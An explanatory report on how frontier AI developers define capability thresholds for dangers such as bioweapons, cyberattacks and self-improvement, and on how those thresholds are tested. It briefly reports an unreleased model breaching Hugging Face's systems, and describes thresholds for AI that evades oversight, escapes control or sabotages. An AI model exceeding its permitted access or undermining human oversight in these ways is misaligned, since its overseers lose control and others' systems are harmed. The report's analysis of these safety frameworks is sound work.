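# How Frontier AI Labs Set Capability Thresholds Without Calibrated Probabilities

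## What a capability threshold is and why it replaces a probability

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which an AI developer says its model needs stronger safeguards. The best-known thresholds come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each company has published a safety framework, a policy that links these thresholds to safeguards and to decisions about training and releasing models. One common threshold is the ability to help a person with little training make a biological weapon. The safeguards range from filters that block dangerous answers to tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

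Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants often set a limit on the probability of the disaster itself. The three AI companies do not, and the best reason for their choice is that nobody has a tested way to estimate the probability that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of ten thousand deaths have the same expected toll, a hundredth of a death, yet many regulators set a separate limit for accidents that kill several people at once. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable estimated risk, stated in terms of both likelihood and severity. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued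 safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public may not face a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and a risk below one in a million counts as broadly acceptable.

A risk threshold for biological weapons might be that releasing a model must not raise the probability of a malicious group acquiring such a weapon with the model's help, anywhere in the world over the next twelve months, by more than 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. (The figure comes from an illustration by Koessler and colleagues, not from any company's policy.) OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead sets a capability threshold, which a model reaches if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with only basic training in a relevant technical field) and so enable them to make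 known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do without the model, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.

A company applying the risk threshold would have to know how many groups want such a weapon, how many of them would use this model, how far they would get and who would stop them. To apply OpenAI's capability threshold, it has to find out what novices can do with and without the model. This is also hard, but the company can at least start, because it has the model to test.

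OpenAI's framework quantifies the severity of harm but not its likelihood. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses the heading "risk level" for its levels, which run from low to critical, but it defines them by what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues therefore class them as capability thresholds. Lawmakers have also used a cruder measure, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations counts as posing systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues would use such a limit only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

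### Calibration, and what thirty quiet releases prove

A company could still ask its experts for a probability and compare it with a limit, but it would be hard to know how reliable their answer is. Probability estimates are calibrated if they match how often the events happen. For example, of 100 events given a 10% chance each, about 10 should occur. If the events are independent, any count from roughly 4 to 16 would be compatible with good calibration, because the number varies by chance. A weather forecaster can collect enough results to check calibration within a year or so, since every day brings a forecast and an outcome.

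There is no such record for AI catastrophes. Suppose that developers have released 30 frontier models without a catastrophe and, generously, that each release carried the same independent probability *p* of causing one. The probability of 30 releases without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.095, or nearly 10% per release. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/*n* after *n* trials with no event, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

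This 10% is no estimate of the danger. The true rate may be tiny. It is the highest rate that the record fails to exclude at the conventional level of confidence, and the record does very little to separate the rates below it:

| True probability of catastrophe per release | Chance of seeing 30 releases without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% |

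The record so far would be unsurprising at a catastrophe rate of either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 releases. To bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000, the figure in the bioweapon example above, developers would need about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe, which would take more than five centuries at one release a week.

Releases also differ from one another. Developers bring out new models because they can do more than the old ones, so a record without harm comes mostly from weaker systems. In April 2025, OpenAI said its confidence that its own models were safe to deploy had until then rested on their limitations, since even the most advanced, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and computer security. Less than seventeen months later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released GPT-6 Astra, its first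 model to reach its highest cybersecurity level. The harmless releases from before 2025 should therefore not count as trials of a model like GPT-6 Astra.

Analysts can estimate a probability without counting past disasters, either by breaking an attack into steps and multiplying the estimated chances of success at each one, or by relying on expert judgment. But each step needs its own evidence, and Koessler and colleagues find little: few past incidents, poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and relevant facts split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections or epidemics might be equally good at estimating these risks, but nobody can check because there is no comparable record of forecasts about AI disasters.

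Probability estimates can still be informative, and Koessler and colleagues want companies to use them when deciding where to set capability thresholds. But a rule such as "stop if the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000" would depend on an estimate that could differ a hundredfold between two competent teams, and probably no observation would settle which team was right.

### If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place

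The frameworks rely on conditional commitments of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place", usually with a deadline. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and it then needs safeguards before deployment. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens a route with no ready precedent, and it then needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Where OpenAI has not yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient for Critical, it must halt further development until it has.

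A company can make this kind of promise years before anyone knows when, or whether, the condition will hold. The people making it also don't need to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. An engineer who puts the chance at 1 in 50 and a colleague who puts it at 1 in 50,000 can support the same promise about novices and pathogens.

Astra is a recent example of a condition that was met, or at first nearly met. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that the model, then unreleased, might have Critical cyber capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to this finding and to a separate incident in which another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, paused many research workloads until they met a stricter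 security standard, stopped one kind of training on models bound for deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some Astra training that already met the standard continued. A preliminary finding about what the model could do was enough to trigger these measures, and OpenAI's account gives no probability of a catastrophe.

Capability is easier to test than risk. A developer can run a test before release, repeat it, and compare the work of people given the model with that of people given only a search engine. Such tests produce results in days or months, without anyone being harmed. Risk also depends on things outside the laboratory, such as how many people want to do harm, their skill and resources, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues judge the results of capability tests to be significantly less uncertain than estimates of risk, though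 they call capability an imperfect proxy for risk.

A capability threshold may be too strict, because a model that could help a terrorist does no harm if no terrorist gets access to it. Koessler and colleagues complain that companies focus mostly on whether a capability could lead to disaster and hardly consider how likely that is. A threshold may also be too lax if harm comes by a route that nobody wrote down. And thresholds in different fields may allow quite different levels of risk without anyone noticing, since there is no common unit for comparing "can help a novice make a known pathogen" with "can automate attacks on well-defended networks".

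Companies that use capability thresholds still judge likelihood, but at other points in the process. OpenAI does so when it writes a threshold, which it sets where it thinks a capability would bring a "meaningful" increase in the risk of severe harm. It does so again after a model crosses the threshold, when its leaders must decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI attaches no number to either term. The threshold removes the need for a probability when deciding whether safeguards are required at all, which is also when a company with a finished model has the most to gain from a low estimate.

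### The three main frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came first, with version 1.0 taking effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions, the latest of which, version 3.3, has been in effect since 26 May 2026. In the versions up to 2.2, reaching certain thresholds required the company to adopt a stricter set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, such as ASL-3. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, added regular Risk Reports on its models. Anthropic says these reports "quantify risk", but a numerical estimate of risk is not necessarily calibrated.

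OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, with four categories of danger and four levels in each. It acknowledged in the framework that its placement of the levels was "speculative". Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical, which apply to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document to meet new laws in California and Europe. By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

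Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. It lists four versions, the latest being version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind calls a capability threshold a Critical Capability Level (CCL). In the April 2026 version, it added another kind of level for certain domains, the Tracked Capability Level.

Within days of Google DeepMind's first version, 16 companies promised at a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that the promise allowed companies to define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or several other things. The three companies already had thresholds based on capabilities.

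### From a feared harm to a decision

To set a capability threshold, a developer starts with a threat model, a specific account of who might cause harm with the model's help and by what steps. For bioweapons, the account might describe a lone novice who can buy equipment but lacks laboratory skill. The developer then defines the threshold as the point at which the model gives this person enough help to succeed. The developer cannot test this by asking volunteers to make a weapon, so it looks for safe tasks whose results can stand in for the dangerous one.

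A model may score poorly only because the testers used it badly. Before trusting the scores, testers therefore try to get the model's best performance with better prompts, extra tools or further training. Biology specialists interpret the results and often disagree.

Someone then has to decide whether the model has reached the level, or whether the evidence is good enough to rule that out. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the company divides this task. Staff write a Capabilities Report, which covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the design of the protections and the evidence that they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place), and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, with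 oversight from a board committee. The company may later find that it set the threshold in the wrong place and change it, and outsiders may want to check whether it applied the original threshold honestly.

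## Choosing the harms and putting the danger level into words

Before a company can specify how capable a model must be to need stronger safeguards, it has to decide which harms to prepare for. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all cover biological and chemical weapons. Their lists of other harms differ, partly because the companies use different criteria to choose them.

### Which harms get a threshold

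OpenAI has an explicit rule. It sets thresholds for a capability if the resulting risk meets five criteria, which it drew up partly with Meta's first framework in mind:

1. *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* The harm meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
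4. *Net new.* Without frontier AI, and with tools like those of 2021, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those people.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* The harm strikes at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once the outcome has occurred.

Under the second criterion, even a severe harm can lack a threshold if the company is badly placed to test for it. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its "Research Categories", dangers it studies without setting High and Critical levels. The knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is largely classified, and OpenAI concluded that people without access to it cannot fully study the problem.

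OpenAI also dropped persuasion, one of the four categories in its first framework. It argued that persuasion does not fit its criteria and that many of the problems need a society-wide response. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He also put the argument to OpenAI's o3 model and got back a recommendation to restore persuasion, at least as a research category. Google DeepMind, by contrast, still has a threshold for "harmful manipulation", though it calls the threshold exploratory.

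The fifth criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, since a slow change in what people believe is neither instantaneous nor clearly impossible to remedy. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) objects to this kind of narrowing across the industry. It recommends that thresholds also cover cumulative harms, such as large-scale discrimination and the decay of democratic norms. The best argument for OpenAI's criterion is that people can notice a slow harm and respond after a release, whereas safeguards against a pandemic have to be in place beforehand. That argument is weaker if the slow harm damages the institutions that would have to respond.

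OpenAI kept self-improvement on its list, although speeding up AI research does not itself injure anyone. It did so because a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. The causal path to harm is much less specific than for a pathogen, so "plausible" must be a fairly flexible criterion.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a method for setting Google DeepMind's thresholds rather than a list of criteria. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, and sets each Critical Capability Level (CCL) at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to take one of them. A model that lacks any one of those capabilities cannot take that path, so the company can clear a model by finding one missing capability for each path, provided it has thought of all the paths. Google DeepMind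 has CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and research that improves AI itself. It also has Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover less severe harms at lower levels of capability. There are two so far, one for CBRN weapons and one for models that might escape human control.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), updated to version 3.4 on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. Another is for the automation of research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons development. The remaining one is for "misaligned" AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, in high-stakes settings. A system reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough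 that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model could cross it without becoming more capable if a company gave it more access, so Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold". Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, which the other three companies all cover.

In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026), Meta starts by naming catastrophic outcomes in three domains: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. For each outcome, it identifies threat scenarios that could produce it, then the capabilities that would make each scenario possible. A model reaches the threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios.

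*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the evaluation group METR, quotes an example of such a chain from Meta's first framework. One outcome was the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and one scenario leading to it was that small groups of such people could consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. The test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which almost no model would do if a rival's model could do the same. A test of whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario is easier to meet but harder to define.

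Starting from outcomes gives each capability on the list a stated reason for being there. If Meta's experts decide that a scenario is impossible, or find another one, they know which thresholds to change. But Meta still has to pick the outcomes. Its first framework required each outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable, which is close to OpenAI's criteria.

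### How bad the harm has to be

The companies use "severe" and "catastrophic" for different amounts of harm. OpenAI's bar is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems." It gives a measure of harm only for its new-weapons threshold, which refers to an event with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI and Anthropic cover legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents, in OpenAI's case its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Google DeepMind uses CCLs for "severe" harm and TCLs for "significant but not severe" harm, but it gives no number for either, even in its glossary.

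An attack that killed 3,000 people would be severe by OpenAI's definition. It may not be catastrophic in Anthropic's sense, because it would kill far fewer people than COVID-19, which killed millions, and probably would not destabilize global systems. A reader cannot tell from Google DeepMind's framework whether the attack would be severe or only significant. The distinction matters because a model that reaches a CCL needs a safety case, a structured argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level, before the company releases it, while a model at a TCL needs only an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards.

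Two companies could therefore agree entirely about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it has reached a dangerous level.

### The wordings side by side

OpenAI's general definitions separate High from Critical by the kind of danger. When OpenAI announced them, it said that High capabilities amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capabilities open new ones. A model that helped a hundred times as many novices make a known pathogen would therefore still be at High, as long as people did the work by a known route.

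The table lists the specific definitions for biology and chemistry, along with the comparable levels at the other two companies.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | For what task | How much help | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" assistance that "enables" them | More frequent attacks with known agents |
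| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work | Not stated | Developing a new threat, or making a regulated or new one from start to finish | "Enable", or no human intervention | For a new threat, comparable to a new agent in the gravest US class |
| Google DeepMind, TCL | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | "Reference scenarios" | "Uplift" | Material risk of "significant but not severe" harm |
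| Google DeepMind, CCL | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | "Reference scenarios" | "Uplift" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate technical degree | Not stated | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | "Significantly help" | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Everything from design to deployment | Replaces one of a small number of top specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

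The three companies agree most closely about the least skilled attackers. All of them have a level for people who could not make a weapon by themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic define these people by education, while Google DeepMind defines them by resources, so a wealthy group without scientists would meet OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions but might not meet Google DeepMind's.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if an expert can use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if the model, once connected to laboratory equipment, can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new agent without a human. Under the second condition, a model that made a long-known pathogen by itself would be Critical, because the new element is the lack of human involvement.

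Google DeepMind's wording is the shortest and the least specific. The framework does not describe the "reference scenarios", and "additional expected harm at severe scale" has at least two readings. In statistics, expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that severe harm starts at 1,000 deaths and that a certain attack would kill 100,000 people. If the additional expected harm must itself be severe, the model has to raise the probability of the attack by at least one percentage point, because 1% of 100,000 is 1,000. If a severe attack only has to become more likely, an increase of one in a million is enough. The first reading requires the kind of probability estimate that a capability threshold is supposed to make unnecessary, while under the second, almost any model that knows some biology would reach the threshold. Google DeepMind presumably intends something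 in between, which its staff have to judge.

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI places High at a model whose impact equals giving every one of its researchers "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers in 2024. The comparison is easy to picture but hard to measure, since no company has run the experiment of hiring a thousand such assistants. Critical is a model that can improve itself recursively, in other words fully automated AI research. OpenAI gives two signs of this, and either is enough:

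- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is an improvement of a full model generation, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.

OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. The lagging indicator has the most exact wording in any of these definitions, although "several months" is imprecise and people could disagree about what counts as a generation. But it is met only after the acceleration has been under way for months. The leading indicator would give earlier warning, but it depends on how people interpret "superhuman". This problem is to some extent a general one, because people can agree more easily on what has already happened than on what a model could do. For bioweapons, a threshold that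 is met only after the event is too late.

Google DeepMind has a similar pair of CCLs for AI research. A model reaches the lower level once its use has sped up AI progress "substantially" from historical rates, and the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The company's TCL for stealth and situational awareness is unusual because it depends on what the company knows as much as on what the model can do. A model reaches it if it can find out enough about its surroundings, and get around basic oversight well enough, that without further safeguards the company "cannot rule out" that the model significantly undermines human control. Poor tests alone could therefore be enough to put a model at this level.

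### One definition in five parts

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the most detailed definition in the table. In May 2026 the company revised it "to better track the threat model of concern". It covers AI systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Four footnotes define several of its terms.

*The actor* is a well-resourced team. Anthropic's example is a program with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international universities. An evaluator can check budgets and doctorates, and recruit test participants who match this description.

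*The baseline* is what this team could do otherwise, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anyone can look up which models those were.

*The task* is the whole job, including, as relevant, designing the agent, testing it, formulating it and disseminating it. A model that is very good at design but no help with formulation should not qualify, unless the team can do the formulation itself. Evaluators could turn this into a checklist, though "as relevant" allows them to drop items.

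*The size of the help* must be enough to replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic gives hundreds of people as an example of how many such specialists there are. This is the cleverest part of the definition because it measures help in people. Two evaluators listing such specialists might come up with 300 and 700 names, and both totals would be in the hundreds. An evaluator who listed 20,000 would clearly be thinking of a lower level of skill.

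*The resulting harm* is an event on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

The words in between are looser. "Functionally substitute" might mean that the model answers questions as well as the specialist does, or that the team gets as far with the model as it would with the specialist. The second is much harder, because a good specialist also notices mistakes that nobody asked about. The definition also makes the empirical assumption that expertise is the main barrier. If the real obstacle is getting hold of materials, the team might fail even with a model that matches the specialist perfectly. Anthropic also does not state how often the team would succeed. "Could" covers both a team that succeeds once in 20 attempts and one that nearly always succeeds.

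Anthropic's threshold for known weapons contains much less that anyone can check. The requirement of an undergraduate technical degree is clear, but it covers both microbiologists and civil engineers, who have very different relevant knowledge. (OpenAI's "relevant" background presumably excludes the engineers.) The threshold has no stated baseline, and "significantly help" and "serious potential" have no footnotes. These gaps matter because the threshold concerns tens of millions of science and engineering graduates, far more people than the hundreds of top specialists a model could replace.

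Measuring models against a baseline from a fixed year, such as 2021 or 2023, shows gradual increases that comparing each model only with the previous one can miss. If each new model raises novices' success rate by two percentage points over the model before it, every release looks harmless compared with its predecessor, but after ten releases the rate has risen by 20 points. But the comparison with a fixed year becomes more artificial every year, because people who learned biology with AI tools can't serve as a true control group.

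### Whether two evaluators would agree

Critics often call these thresholds vague, but judging that criticism fairly requires a standard. The companies accepted a modest one at the Seoul summit in 2024, in text quoted by Raman and colleagues: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires developers to define "measurable" tiers of risk.

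A stricter version is that independent evaluators with the same evidence should reach the same verdict. Experts who have seen different tests may disagree because of the tests, so we couldn't use their disagreement to judge the definition. If they disagree after reading the same evidence, the cause must be the definition's wording or the way they draw conclusions from the evidence.

A company could measure agreement by giving a set of such files to several evaluators, but it would have to correct for chance. If two evaluators each answer "not crossed" 80% of the time without reading the files, they will agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two evaluators agreed on 75% of the files, kappa would be (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22, which is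 a poor result on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The following invented case tests OpenAI's High level for biology. A company recruits 200 volunteers who have a bachelor's degree in biology and little laboratory experience. It gives half of them its model and the other half the tools available in 2021. Everyone attempts a harmless procedure that all sides accept as a fair stand-in for making a known pathogen. Two of the 100 volunteers with the older tools succeed, compared with nine of the 100 with the model.

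Two careful readers can agree on how most of the definition applies. The volunteers are novices in OpenAI's sense, the baseline is the right one, the help is counterfactual because the control group went without it, and the task represents a known threat. They disagree about whether the help is large enough to be "meaningful" and to "enable" novices to create the threat.

The first reader concludes that the model has reached the High level because it multiplied the success rate by four and a half. Among 1,000 people who tried, about 90 would succeed instead of 20, and one success might be enough to kill thousands.

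The second reader concludes that it is not, because 91 of 100 volunteers failed even with the model. A typical novice still cannot do it, so the model has enabled only a few unusually able or lucky people.

Both have read the definition correctly, and neither disputes the numbers. They disagree because OpenAI does not state what share of novices a model has to enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, points out that it is unclear whether the level means enabling 0.01% of novices or 100%, a difference of a factor of 10,000. If 1,000 novices wanted to make such a weapon, 0.01% would mean a one-in-ten chance that even one of them succeeds, while 100% would mean that all of them do.

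The same two readers would divide differently over Anthropic's wording for known weapons, which requires that the model "significantly" help novices. A reader who denies that the model enables novices might still concede that it helps them. But Anthropic also requires that novices be able to deploy the weapon, which the trial did not cover.

A number would settle part of the dispute. OpenAI could write that a model reaches High if it raises the success rate of such volunteers by at least five percentage points. The invented model raised it by seven, so both readers would have to agree that it reaches High. Yet with 100 people in each group, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 13 points, so the true increase could well be below five. The definition would also need a rule for this uncertainty. For example, it could use the middle estimate, or count the model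 as High unless the company shows that the increase is below five.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also calls the High level for cybersecurity "pretty vague". A model reaches that level if it removes bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for instance by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. The critique objects more to the focus on automation than to the vagueness of "reasonably hardened", since a model might make human hackers far more effective long before it automates their work. Two evaluators could agree that a model does not automate anything and both miss that danger. The critique also says the Critical level for cybersecurity "sounds extremely high", but GPT-6 Astra reached it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The critique accepts the High level for self-improvement and does not consider models below it frightening in that respect.

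The thresholds are thus vague about the size of the help but mostly clear about the actor and the baseline. This vagueness matters only for models with intermediate success rates. If no volunteer succeeds with the model, or 90 out of 100 do, any two readers will agree on whether it is High. But if one reader would declare High at a success rate of 5% and another at 50%, they will disagree for as long as models take to get from 5% to 50%. If progress is slow, a company could spend several years releasing models without the safeguards that half the experts think necessary. With fast progress, the disagreement might last only two or three releases, but the company would also have less time to build the safeguards.

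### Why companies leave the wording loose

Labs usually defend qualitative thresholds by saying that nobody knows enough yet to be precise. Microsoft, in a passage that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, prefers them because they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI bases its decisions on test results and "holistic judgment".

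Anthropic's experience supports this defense. Its first policy relied on tests specified in advance. It gave them up in October 2024, explaining in the policy's changelog that such tests "may miss emerging risks" or be too cautious compared with the real threshold of concern. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. Anthropic now says it cannot specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, though it does not commit to meeting that standard itself regardless of what its competitors do.

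A numerical threshold chosen too early could measure the wrong thing. Suppose that in 2023 a company had defined the danger level as 80% on a written virology exam. Evaluators would have agreed on which models reached it. But a model might pass the exam and be of little use to a novice who keeps contaminating the samples, while another might fail and still be dangerous because it can watch a video of the novice's work and point out the mistake. In statistical terms, the exam would be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree, but it might not be valid, meaning that it measures the right thing. This risk is greatest for companies that depend heavily on quantitative benchmarks, as METR's comparison found that xAI and the coding company Magic did.

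The defense is convincing for tests but much less so for definitions. A company can state what success rate among novices would worry it without committing to a way of measuring that rate. Anthropic's own footnotes already use reference points of this kind, such as "hundreds" of specialists, the models of 2023 and the scale of COVID-19. None of these ties the company to a particular test, and all would still apply if its methods changed completely. The changelog doesn't explain why "significantly" could not have a footnote too.

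Companies may have other reasons to avoid a number. One respectable reason is that developers might aim to stay just below a published limit, as firms sometimes do with emissions tests. Another is that a company that wrote "10% of novices" would have to explain publicly why it tolerates 9%. Reluctance to do that is understandable, but it suggests that the loose wording hides a judgment about acceptable risk that somebody in the company has to make anyway.

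Whoever interprets the loose wording makes that judgment, usually someone inside the company. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include making judgment calls about what the policy means. Even if they decide conscientiously, they do so after the model exists and with a release date in view. The point of writing the threshold in advance was to settle the question before anyone had a stake in the answer. Anthropic acknowledges part of the difficulty, writing that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is.

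Raman and colleagues recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that include a margin of safety for uncertainty and use a suitable baseline to separate minimal from substantial increases in risk. For the invented model, this would mean choosing a defensible figure, such as an increase of five percentage points, setting it on the cautious side, and correcting it when better evidence arrives. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the company's interpretation of "significantly", which outsiders can't see.

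## Turning the definition into tests with cut-off scores

Evaluators give the model, or people using it, a safe stand-in for the dangerous task and set a score at which they would start to worry.

### Four inferences between a threshold and a score

Getting from a definition such as Anthropic's threshold for known weapons to a score takes four inferences:

1. *From the threshold to a threat model.* One threat model might be a few science graduates trying to build a known virus from its published genetic sequence. Evaluators infer that the threat models they have written cover the routes that matter. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a compelling case that no untested threat model carried a substantial amount of risk.
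2. *From the threat model to a bottleneck.* They look for a step at which such attackers usually fail, and infer that the attackers could not skip it or get past it without the model.
3. *From the bottleneck to a proxy evaluation.* They replace that step with a harmless task, and infer that a model that does badly on the harmless task would also be little use for the real one.
4. *From the proxy evaluation to a cut-off.* They pick a score, and infer that a model below it gives too little help to matter.

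If the four inferences were independent and each had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be only 66%.

The choice of bottleneck is particularly uncertain in biology. In its May 2025 system card (the report a developer publishes alongside a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that it did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. Most of the experts it surveyed thought laboratory skill was important, but some thought its importance as a barrier was overstated. If the majority is right, a written test misses an important obstacle.

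### Questions, long tasks and trials with people

Knowledge questions are the simplest kind of test. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, consists of questions about practical laboratory problems, some of them shown in images. In the version Anthropic uses, a model gets a question right only if it picks every true statement and no false one, which is why expert virologists average 22.1%. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But these questions can't show whether a novice would think to ask the right question or could carry out the steps in a laboratory.

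In long agent tasks, the model uses software tools to work through many steps on its own. Anthropic has two such tasks that cover designing a complex process for acquiring a pathogen, including the laboratory protocols. In 2025 it treated a score below 50% as ruling the danger out and a score above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold. Scores in between required more testing.

A controlled uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic argues that the comparison group should have the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. These trials match the wording of the thresholds most closely, because the thresholds are about helping people, but they are slow and most have been small.

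### The Claude Opus 4 trial

The trial in the Claude Opus 4 system card tested whether the model helps people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited participants through two outside companies and put them in groups of 8 to 10. They had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

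The control group scored 25% on average (± 13), the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (± 11), and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (± 13). Anthropic divides the assisted score by the control score to get the uplift, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

Anthropic had two cut-offs. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk at an acceptable level, while an uplift of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Anthropic attributes these figures to its "threat analysis" but publishes no derivation. It adds that planning on paper is a much weaker proxy than a real attempt, which also takes materials, persistence and laboratory skill. It says it used a similar cut-off anyway to be conservative.

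No result in this trial could have reached the upper cut-off, so only the 2.8 cut-off could affect the outcome. Because the control group scored 25%, the uplift would have been only 4 even if everyone in the assisted group had written a perfect plan. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, its maximum was 0.75. Both upper limits correspond to a control score of 20% and an assisted score of 100%, which may be how Anthropic arrived at them.

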